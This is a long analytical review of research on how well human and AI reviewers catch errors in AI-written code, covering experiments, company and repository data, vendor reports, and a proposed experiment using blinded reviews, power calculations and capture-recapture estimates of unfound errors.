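This is weaker evidence than it looks that a model cannot detect the errors of its relatives, because the reviewers could also comment without blocking a program. When Dong counted any comment as a catch, the Anthropic model caught 59% of the wrong programs and the OpenAI model 35%. The Anthropic model also commented on more of the correct programs (34% compared with 19%). In signal detection terms, its criterion for blocking was much higher, so its catch rate based on blocking greatly understated its ability to notice problems. Dong also ran the two models with different settings, so the comparison does not show which company's model is the better reviewer.

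Reviewers miss some errors because the task description leaves out information they need. Models from three families read each of 110 wrong programs twenty times and never blocked 57 of them. Two AI raters agreed that in 44 of those 57 cases, the written task did not settle what the program should do in the situation that the hidden test checked. Even a reviewer with entirely different training would have had to guess. The raters made this judgement after the results were known, and other reviewers did flag some programs with unclear tasks, so a vague description makes an error harder to catch but not impossible.

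Automated tests written from a precise specification can catch errors of this kind. In Zietsman's experiment, such tests caught every planted bug, including the medical one. The trial favored the tests, because whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were.

Dong's separate study of faulty datasets is a fairer comparison of a program with a model. A program based on each dataset's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty items, an AI reviewer caught 65, and both missed 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 26. Their misses therefore overlapped much less than those of Song's two models, as one might expect from such different kinds of checks.

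## What company records, repositories and surveys show

Outside experiments, researchers have to infer errors from evidence such as reviewers' comments, changes that developers later undo and bugs that users report.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed records from a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

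| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

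The revert rate shows no sign that this did harm. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company. The researchers estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level raised pull requests per developer to 1.8 times their earlier level and reverts per developer to 1.4 times. That is about 22% fewer reverts per pull request, but colleagues and users still had 40% more reverts per developer to deal with.

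### Better code or weaker review?

If reviewers comment whenever they find an error, the average number of these comments per change is the error rate times the catch rate, p × c. This number can fall because p fell, in which case fewer errors escape review, or because c fell, in which case more do.

| Per 100 changes | At the start | If the code improves | If review weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reaching review | 20 | 10 | 20 |
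| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Errors escaped | 8 | 4 | 14 |

At the company, the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell by almost half. That drop is consistent with either outcome, so the two can't be told apart from the comments alone.

Reverts suggest that the code improved, or at least that review did not get much worse, but they are an incomplete measure of the errors that escape review. A revert happens only if somebody notices the error and decides to undo the whole change. AI has made repairs easier to write, so developers may now fix a faulty change that they would once have reverted.

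At the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer at the company opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before. The published averages imply that bug fixes rose from about 14 to about 20 per 100 pull requests, while reverts fell from roughly 3.3 to 2.6. The reverts suggest that escaped errors per change fell by a fifth, but they may have risen by more than 40% if bug fixes are the better measure.

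Neither conclusion is safe, because the researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker and could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new bugs or old ones. Among pull requests without the AI label, the share of fixes stayed at about 15%, so the growth came from fixes that developers wrote with AI. These developers may have been fixing old bugs that nobody had thought worth the time before. The researchers also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI writes tidier titles than people do. This may explain some of the increase, but it does not seem to explain all of it.

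One study tried to link bug fixes to the changes that might have caused them. After merging an AI-written pull request, a developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. The developers who used AI were busier. After allowing for this, the remaining difference was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

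However, this test could easily miss a small increase, because in almost half of all cases the author opened some bug fix in the same repository within a week. The published p-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so there could still be two additional fixes for every 100 AI-written pull requests. That would be a lot if only a few in 100 used to contain an escaped error. Extending the window to two weeks gave a similar result. Neither window would capture errors that take months to surface, which are the ones a better model is most likely to leave behind.

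The effect of the drop in human review depends on how many errors the AI reviewers caught, which nobody measured. Suppose that people catch half of the errors in whatever they review. Without any AI review, the fall in human coverage from 89% to 68% would have raised the overall miss rate from 55.5% to 66%, a factor of about 1.2. A model that made 16% fewer errors would have offset that. With AI review, the miss rate would not have risen if the AI caught at least 23% of the errors in the changes it read, assuming that its misses were independent of people's. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 48% of the bugs in CRBugBench, but Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, so the company's AI reviewers could have been well above or well below that threshold.

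The records also contain a little evidence against the idea that people approve AI-written code without careful review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were no less likely to get a human review. Reviewers seem to have given all code less attention because they had too much to read, not because they trusted AI in particular. But the label was not assigned at random, and developers may have used AI for changes that needed more discussion.

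Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during this study, but the study is of limited use for measuring the effect of a better model. The logs do not record which model a developer used, and AI use rose steeply around each release. When the researchers applied their method to a hypothetical release in August 2025, a month without a real one, it estimated as large a jump in output as it had for the real releases. The company's experience is therefore evidence about the effect of using much more AI while the models were also improving.

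### Several hundred firms

This company was unusually keen on AI, so its results may not be typical. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a platform companies use to monitor their engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some took longer over legal and security checks. The study compared changes over time at firms that had just adopted a tool with those at firms that had not yet adopted one. It found that coding agents made reviews take longer, and that a larger share of code changes needed revision before approval.

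Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August. Woodruff (2026) reports the main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
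| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Reviewers commented more on each change, and firms moved people from coding to reviewing, which is nearly the opposite of what happened at the company with the doubling target. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

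Workload may explain the difference. In the average firm, labour spent on review grew about as fast as the number of lines, so reviewers could give each line as much time as before. The company that He and colleagues studied had three times as much to review but only one and a half times as many reviewers. Reviewers may maintain their standards until the volume becomes unmanageable, rather than becoming steadily less careful. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, a firm could protect its catch rate by limiting how much each person has to review.

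Taken at face value, the figures from the 655 firms even suggest that catch rates rose. Suppose that 100 pull requests used to contain 20 errors, of which reviewers caught 10. If comments rise in step with caught errors, reviewers now catch 13.9 per 100 pull requests. If bug reports rise in step with escaped errors, and the number of developers is unchanged, the same 10 escaped errors are now spread over 36% more pull requests, or 7.4 per 100. The error rate has then risen slightly, from 20 to 21.2 per 100, while the catch rate has risen from 50% to 65%.

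Those exact numbers are not reliable. Many review comments are about names or structure, and AI-written changes may just attract more of them. Bug reports depend on people using the software, and much of the extra code had apparently not yet become finished work. Completed tasks rose by 13.7%, and bug reports per completed task fell by only about 12%. Still, a large increase in escaped errors would probably have shown up in the bug reports of 655 firms, unless the new errors were ones users rarely notice.

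Woodruff also cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably better run than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-written changes, after which the firm required a senior engineer to approve any AI-written code.

The paper also gives firms a reason to review less. In its simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% if review stays at its current speed and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff points out that a team can shorten approval times either by making smaller changes and writing better tests or by letting one model approve another's work, and that these two approaches look the same on a dashboard.

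Both economists' samples cover firms before and after they started using agents. People wrote most of the earlier code, so the results are much better evidence about switching from people to AI than about switching from a weaker model to a stronger one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares generations of tools, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

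If all those commits ended up in releases, the average release would contain more than twice as many as before, and users would meet more than twice as many new errors in each release even if the number of escaped errors per commit stayed the same. More likely, much of the added code goes into unreleased projects, where errors do no harm yet. The study did not measure errors, so it does not show which of these is happening.

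### What happens to agents' pull requests in public

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) compared pull requests by autonomous agents with those by people in open-source projects, where reviews are public. It found that projects rejected the agents' more often. Pull requests by OpenAI's Codex took about a tenth as long to close as human ones, so the researchers questioned how thoroughly anyone had reviewed them.

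A quick approval may still follow a careful review, though, because someone who asks an agent for a change may read and test the result before opening the pull request, which is when the measured review time starts. Rejection rates can also be high without reviewers catching many errors, because projects also reject working changes that nobody wanted.

Acceptance rates also vary too much between settings to measure quality. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others by the same author. In data from the analytics vendor LinearB, AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones, according to Dev Interrupted's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* (2026). An employee usually keeps working on a change until colleagues accept it, and that alone could produce a high merge rate at a company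 with an output target.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) sorted open-source pull requests by whether a person, an AI or both had worked on them. Most of those by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. About two thirds of the joint pull requests came from people who had contributed little to the code they were changing. Projects take longer to merge such people's changes than core members' when no AI is involved, but they approve the AI-assisted ones faster than core members' changes and with less scrutiny.

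That pattern is worrying because outsiders using AI are the least likely to know that a number must not be negative or that a function has a strange history. But the cause may be innocent, such as outsiders using AI mostly for small fixes to things like documentation, which need little review. *On Autopilot?* leaves the question of who gets which tasks to future research.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* measures attention more directly, by counting human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of code in the repositories of 224 organisations. Its baseline is the rate in early 2024, before its methods detected any AI-written pull requests. By June 2026, AI-written pull requests received comments at 36% of that rate, and pull requests with no trace of AI at 46%.

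The second figure is more informative. If comments had become rarer only because AI writes better code, they should have stayed about as common on code that people wrote themselves. Some of the code counted as human-written was probably written by AI, since the methods found AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end and must have missed a good deal. Longer pull requests would also lower the number of comments per line. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the same number of comments on each would mean 43% fewer per line. Even so, reviewers in these organisations may well be reading less closely now, whoever wrote the code.

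The study also followed "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Colleagues formally reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% later. These developers were reviewed less closely than others from the start, perhaps because they were senior or worked on their own projects. Even so, the people who produce the most AI code seem to have the fewest others reading their code.

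Some studies follow the code after the merge. He and colleagues cite one by Popescu and colleagues, which found that agent-written code churns more than human code, meaning that developers rewrite or delete it sooner. Churn can be a sign that errors escaped review, or that code is now so easy to generate that people throw it away and ask for another version. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers extending someone else's program found it no harder when the original author had used AI.

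Almost all of this research treats "AI-written" as a single category. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work as static because it does not follow how agents' contributions and their reviews change over time. Determining whether catch rates fall as models improve requires that comparison over time, but repositories seldom record which model wrote a change.

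### Tracing known bugs back to AI

Another approach is to start from known bugs and estimate how many were written by AI. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran software that tries to recognise AI-written code on a collection of bugs introduced after 2021. It flagged as AI-written 10.79% of the bugs from the US government's vulnerability database and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs.

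Those percentages are of little use unless we know how much of the code AI wrote. If it wrote 5%, then 10.79% of the bugs would be about twice its share of the code. If it wrote 30%, the same figure would mean AI code was much less buggy than human code.

There is also good reason to distrust the detector. In eight active repositories, it measured a decline in the share of AI-written code from 2021 to 2025, while every other source shows an increase. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they had no confirmed examples of AI-written code to check the results against. One plausible explanation for the decline is that newer models write code that looks more like a person's. If so, the detector would miss more and more of their bugs, and any count that relied on it would make newer models look safer than they are.

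### Vendors' figures

The most alarming numbers come from companies that sell software to engineering teams. In 2025, Faros AI, an analytics vendor, reported on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. In March 2026, Faros AI reported on 22,000 developers. Osmani writes that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams went from low to high AI use, and that the median review took more than five times as long.

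The 2025 report suggests that escapes per change fell and the 2026 report suggests that they rose, though people quote both as evidence that AI code breaks more often. If the bug count and the pull requests in the 2025 report refer to the same teams, 9% more bugs in 98% more pull requests means 45% fewer bugs per pull request. In the 2026 report, incidents per pull request more than tripled. Bugs and incidents are different things, however, and the comparisons may have differed in other ways.

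Weaker review alone is unlikely to explain the 2026 figure, a 3.4-fold rise in incidents per change. If changes contained no more errors than before, and each missed error was still as likely to cause an incident, reviewers would have to miss 3.4 times as many errors. That is possible only if they initially caught more than 70% of errors, and in the experiments with planted bugs, uninstructed reviewers usually caught well under half. So if the figure is right, either the changes also contained more errors, perhaps because they were larger, or the errors did more damage, or the teams started recording incidents that they used to ignore.

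There are several reasons to give such reports less weight than the studies by He and colleagues and by Chen and Stratton:

- Customers are not a sample of all companies, and a vendor's customers change from one year to the next.
- Teams that use AI heavily may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with AI. They may be younger, or be building new products, which break more often.
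- The vendor decides what counts as a defect or an incident, and outsiders cannot inspect the data.
- A worrying result helps to sell a product that promises to get the problem under control.

Chen and Stratton also used data from a vendor's customers, but they compared each firm with its own past and with firms that had not yet adopted the tools. The vendor, Jellyfish, reviewed the manuscript only to check that it disclosed nothing confidential.

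Companies that sell AI reviewers or scanners instead count the problems their tools report in AI-written and human-written code. These counts differ from the number of actual errors because they include false alarms and omit whatever the tool misses. If a tool is stricter about habits that are common in AI code, the AI code will also look worse. The counts don't measure how many errors escape review, since someone can still fix a problem that the tool reports before the merge.

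Build records have a similar limitation. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, found in 28 million runs that the success rate had dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. The number of runs rose 59%, yet the median team got 7% less through to its main branch, the accepted version of the code. Agents often run the tests many times while they work, and some of those runs normally fail, so a lower success rate may mean only that more of the trial and error now happens in runs that CircleCI records. At most, the figures show that a lot of faulty code exists before acceptance, and they don't measure how much of it gets through.

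### Old bugs that come to light late

Records of the errors that reviewers missed are incomplete, which makes human reviewers' past catch rates look higher than they were. Suppose that reviewers caught 80 errors in the code a project accepted in 2015 and that users reported another 20 over the following years. The catch rate looks like 80%. If an AI now searches the same code and finds 30 more errors that were there from the start, the catch rate was at most 80 out of 130, or 62%.

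In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 caught 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. An AI reviewer this capable will presumably also find bugs that nobody has noticed yet, including some in old and heavily reviewed code.

A lower starting catch rate makes the feared outcome less likely because the miss rate can't grow as much. In this example, the miss rate can grow by a factor of at most 2.6, rather than 5.

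Late discoveries can also make recent code look worse than it is. When developers use AI to search a project for old bugs, bug fixes and published vulnerabilities increase, even though people made those errors years ago. Some of the extra bug fixes at the company with the doubling target may have come from such searches. Comparing errors by the year they were made has the opposite effect, because errors from 2026 have had only months to surface, while those from 2015 have had more than a decade.

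### What reviewers say

Google surveyed nearly 5,000 professional developers for its 2025 DORA report. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* summarises the report as linking AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability, meaning more changes that fail in use or need unplanned repairs. The instability fits the bleaker vendor figures better than it fits the flat revert rate at one company or the flat bug reports across 655 companies. But the survey relies on developers' own estimates, and teams that rush may be more likely both to adopt AI and to break things.

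*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. Of these, 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since such changes became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Many also complained of low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. The few who added comments were most bothered by submissions that lacked context, that nobody seemed to take responsibility for, or whose authors merely passed on what a tool had written.

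Those warning signs are sensible but may become less useful. A better model can write a well-organised description of a change and give plausible reasons for it, whether or not the person submitting the change has read it. Reviewers who rely on signs of effort would then let more changes through with less scrutiny, even if they were just as suspicious of careless work.

In the survey that Kerner describes, only 26% of engineers and engineering leaders were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. Their caution has some basis, since programmers in the experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues scored slightly lower on questions about their own code when they had written it with AI. But the survey answer doesn't show what people do when they doubt their understanding. They may read the change again, or approve it because 20 others are waiting. Of the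 respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 14% said that their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored that survey, sells an AI reviewer, so it benefits if engineering leaders believe what its chief executive told Kerner, that "review is the only gate left." However, Chen and Stratton found the same bottleneck independently of the company.

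Repositories also don't record all reviewing. *On Autopilot?* found no explicit review for most of the open-source changes that a person and an AI had made together, but GitHub records a review only when somebody responds to the pull request. That leaves out the reviewing a developer does by reading through an agent's work before submitting it. None of these surveys included a question about whether this private reading catches as many errors as a colleague would.

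## How the net effect could be measured

Researchers can't tell from company records which changes originally contained errors, but they could find out in an experiment. Santos de Moura and colleagues have in effect done half of one by running attack tests on programs from successive model versions, but nobody reviewed the programs. A study that added reviewers would measure both the error rate and the catch rate for the same code.

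### The experiment

It could go like this:

1. Researchers write several hundred tasks for real projects and keep them private, so that no model has seen the solutions in training.
2. Three successive versions of a model attempt every task several times, in the same agent program. The agent can run the project's visible tests, and every change it submits counts.
3. Reviewers receive changes at random, without learning which version wrote them. Nobody reviews two solutions to the same task. Reviewers can run the code, and they must explain any error they report.
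4. Hidden tests and attacks establish which changes contain errors. Where a task has a formal specification, a proof can do so.
5. People who know neither the version nor the reviewer's verdict grade the severity of each error.

The models need several attempts because their results vary between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites measurements in which single-run scores on a well-known benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points.

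The study's main result would be the number of errors per task that get past review, at each level of severity. Errors should be counted per task rather than per change because a better model submits more changes. The study should also report the error rate and the catch rate for each type of error. If the overall catch rate falls while the rate for each type stays the same, the cause is a composition effect, meaning that a larger share of the errors are of types that reviewers catch less often.

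Reviewers have to explain the errors they report because they can reject a faulty change for the wrong reason. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, took pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one faulty, and showed AI reviewers one design at a time. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight AI reviewers on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real changes that each introduced a vulnerability. In about two thirds of the misses, the reviewer had reported a problem in the right file, but it was not the vulnerability.

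The hidden tests need checking too. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "faulty" designs were correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to miss.

Mistakes in the tests distort the measured catch rate more as code improves. Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of real errors and approve all correct code, and that the tests wrongly fail 1% of correct programs. With an error rate of 20%, the measured catch rate is 58%. With an error rate of 2%, about a third of the programs that fail the tests are actually correct, and the measured catch rate drops to 40% even though reviewers are just as good at catching errors. Someone should therefore check by hand every program that reviewers approved but that failed the tests.

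### Harder errors or less careful reviewers?

Hiding the model's version from reviewers shows how hard its errors are to find, but it removes the effect of the model's reputation. Mixing changes from several versions also means that all reviewers see errors equally often. In real work, a team that switches to a better model knows about the switch and then sees fewer errors.

A second group of reviewers could therefore work under realistic conditions, with each reviewer given changes from only one version of the model and told which version it is. The researchers would also mix some of the old model's faulty changes in with the new model's, without telling the reviewers. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors among the old model's changes but only 50% among the new model's, they are reviewing the new model's changes less carefully, because the errors are the same. If they catch 60% in both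 settings but only 40% of the new model's own errors, the new errors are harder to catch.

Grading the difficulty of errors without using the reviewers' results would also help. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) does this for faults in AI-written code by measuring what share of a large set of tests detects each fault. About 16% of the faults were each detected by more than 99% of the tests. But an error that most tests reveal can still be hard to notice by reading, as Zietsman's interest-rate function showed. A second measure could be how many times in 20 attempts an AI reviewer that stays the same throughout the study finds the error.

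### How many reviews it would take

Suppose the catch rate falls from 50% to 30%. A study should have a good chance of detecting such a fall, conventionally 80%, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of errors it needs for each model is

n = [1.96 × √(2c̄(1 − c̄)) + 0.84 × √(c₀(1 − c₀) + c₁(1 − c₁))]² / (c₀ − c₁)²

where c₀ and c₁ are the two catch rates and c̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With catch rates of 50% and 30%, n is about 93.

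Ninety-three errors per model does not sound like many, but reviewers have to read a lot of sound code to meet that many.

| Share of reviewed changes with an error | Reviews needed to meet 93 errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9,300 |
| 2% | 4,650 |
| 10% | 930 |
| 50% | 186 |

At ten minutes each, 4,650 human reviews take 775 hours. If the new model makes half as many errors, its group needs twice as many reviews. AI reviews are much cheaper. Claude Opus 5.5's reviews in SecPRBench cost an estimated $0.44 each, so 4,650 would cost about $2,000.

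These numbers hold only if every review is independent. In practice, each reviewer checks many changes, and some reviewers are better than others. If each reviewer sees ten faulty changes and the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many errors, or about 177 per model.

Detecting the net effect by counting escaped errors takes even more reviews. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, escaped errors fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 changes. Detecting that difference would take about 14,700 reviews per model.

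The researchers can measure the error rate without reviewers by running the hidden tests on as many programs as they can afford to generate. Once they know both models' error rates precisely, they only need the miss rates to calculate how many errors escape review, and about 90 reviewed errors per model are again enough.

Comparing results task by task can save more, because some tasks are hard for every model. For results that are either right or wrong, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two systems' results differ. In SecPRBench, for example, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed four that GPT-5.6 sol found. If the models were equally good, those 62 cases should have split roughly evenly, so the newer model is clearly better.

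Jarmak points out that published effects from small studies tend to be exaggerated, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance when the sample is small. The experiment by Wen and colleagues may be an example, since it had ten students and a barely significant result.

### Enriched samples

The easiest way to reduce the number of reviews needed to measure the catch rate is to show reviewers a larger share of faulty changes than normal. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so a single miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample chosen to contain 40 defects, a miss changes it by 2.5 points.

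The researchers then have to weight the results to match real work. Jarmak's enriched sample has 40 routine items, 40 borderline ones and 40 defects, whereas the real proportions are 95%, 3% and 2%. A reviewer who objects to 10% of the routine items, 50% of the borderline ones and 60% of the defects would object to 40% of the sample but only about 12% of real work.

Weighting cannot correct for changes in the reviewers' behaviour. People miss fewer errors when errors are common, so an enriched sample overstates the catch rate. If half the changes in both groups are faulty, the sample also hides any loss of vigilance caused by the new model's lower error rate. An enriched sample is therefore good for testing whether the new model's errors are harder to find, but testing vigilance requires realistic error rates. Since AI reviews are cheap, a study could use natural samples for AI reviewers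 and enriched ones for people.

### Planted bugs as a measuring tool

Planting bugs saves even more work, because nobody has to find the errors first. Mills proposed the idea for software testing in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001).

Suppose a team plants 20 bugs in its code, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real bugs. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers caught 75% of both, so the code had 40 real bugs and 10 remain. But if reviewers caught only half of the real bugs, the code had 60 and 30 remain.

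According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others objected that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. Mahmud tested this on twelve AI reviewers. For 42 hardware designs, the benchmark contained both a real bug made by an AI and an artificial one made by changing a single operator. Together, the reviewers had 504 chances to find each kind of bug, and they missed the real ones 28 times (5.6%) and the artificial ones nine times (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, while a model's own bug is in code written to look right.

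A team that plants the same kinds of bugs every year can tell whether its reviewers are getting less careful, but not whether they still catch the model's own errors as those become harder to spot. Planting real errors from an earlier version of the model would be more realistic, but they would still differ from the new model's errors.

Planting several bugs in one file saves reviewing time but may make the measured catch rate too low. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the AI model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of planted vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, 55% in files with three and 39% in files with nine. Models in the study often stopped after reporting a few vulnerabilities.

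### Errors that nobody finds

Undiscovered errors are the main difficulty in measuring the net effect outside an experiment, because they make the measured catch rate too high and the measured error rate too low.

Suppose the old model makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 50, users discover another 40, and 10 are never found. The true catch rate is 50%, but the team knows of only 90 errors, so it measures 56%. A new model also makes 100 errors, but they are harder to find, so reviewers catch 30, users discover 20, and 50 are never found. The true catch rate has dropped to 30%, but the team measures 30 out of 50, or 60%. The team's records show 44% fewer errors and slightly better reviewing, although the new model makes as many errors as the old one and reviewers miss 70 of them instead of 50.

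Some undiscovered errors may never do any harm, but an undiscovered vulnerability can do serious harm once an attacker finds it. The proposed experiment reduces this problem because hidden tests can catch errors that reviewers miss. It cannot remove the problem, because people only write tests for errors they have thought of.

### Estimating the unfound errors

Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If half of the animals in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the population. Eick and colleagues applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections in 1992.

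For code, two reviewers check the same changes independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds ten, including six that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer also finds half of all errors, the ten errors are half of the total, which must be 20. The formula is

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

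or 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so an estimated four remain.

A team can do this without knowing any of the true errors in advance, but it has to keep the reviewers from seeing each other's comments, discard false alarms and record which errors both reviewers found. Most individual changes contain too few errors for the formula to work, so the team has to add up the results from hundreds of changes.

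The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. When they are not, both reviewers tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so their overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If the code in the example also contained ten errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30.

The bias also grows as a model improves. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which a reviewer catches 90% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones.

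| Per 1,000 changes | Old model (80 easy errors, 20 hard) | New model (8 easy errors, 16 hard) |
|---|---|---|
| True number of errors | 100 | 24 |
| Errors found by each reviewer | 76 | 10.4 |
| Errors found by both | 65.6 | 7.1 |
| Estimated number of errors | 88 | 15.2 |
| Estimated catch rate of one reviewer | 86% | 68% |
| True catch rate of one reviewer | 76% | 43% |

The estimate is 12% too low for the old model and 37% too low for the new one. By these estimates, the number of errors that get past one reviewer has fallen by 60%, but it has actually fallen by 43%.

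Some versions of the method allow for errors of unequal difficulty. The best known is the jackknife. For k reviewers, its simplest form adds (k − 1)/k times the number of errors that only one reviewer found to the total number of different errors found. In the example with 12 and ten errors, this gives 16 + 10/2 = 21. The idea is that if many errors turned up only once, the reviewers probably missed many others.

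Briand and colleagues tested six such formulas on data from professionals at NASA, who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough. Even the jackknife, the best formula for three inspectors, was typically 27% too low. It became reasonably accurate with four or more, and they recommend it. Most later evaluations agree, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam instead correct the estimate with a factor based on experience (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*), but a factor based on an old AI model's errors may be wrong for a new one's.

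Few teams have four people to review every change. Any team can run four AI reviewers instead, but AI reviewers often miss the same errors as one another. Three tests in which researchers knew the true number of errors show how much this matters.

| Reviewers | Errors found by each | Errors found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol, on SecPRBench | 202 and 148 | 144 | 208 | 265 |
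| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in Song's test | 56 and 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 |
| A checking program and an AI reviewer, in Dong's test of datasets | 92 and 65 | 45 | 133 | 140 |

The two GPT models together found 206 of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench and missed 59, although the formula gives an estimate of only about two missed. Adding other companies' models helps but does not solve the problem, because all eight AI reviewers missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. Yang, Yang and colleagues would have expected fewer than one such vulnerability if the reviewers' misses had been independent. Some of those misses may be due to strict grading rather than shared blind spots.

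The estimate from Dong's test, which combined two very different kinds of checks, was only 5% too low. A team that wants to estimate its unfound errors should therefore combine methods that are as different as possible, such as a person reading the code, an AI reviewer and a tool that feeds the program random inputs. The team should treat the result as a minimum unless the methods specialise in different errors, because then the overlap is small and the estimate can be too high.

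### Reviewing old code again

A team can also look for escaped errors by having a newer AI reviewer search code the team accepted long ago. To compare two model versions, the team could take 1,000 accepted changes from each and search them with the same reviewer and the same budget. People would then confirm the reported errors.

No reviewer finds every error, so the counts need adjusting. In Yang and colleagues' CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 caught 64% of the bugs that had escaped human review. Suppose it finds 64 escaped errors in the old model's code and 32 in the new model's. Dividing by 64% gives estimates of 100 and 50 escaped errors. But CRBugBench contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. If Opus 5 catches 64% of the old model's escaped errors but only 32% of the new model's, the true number is 100 for both, and the apparent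 improvement comes entirely from Opus 5 missing a larger share of the new model's errors.

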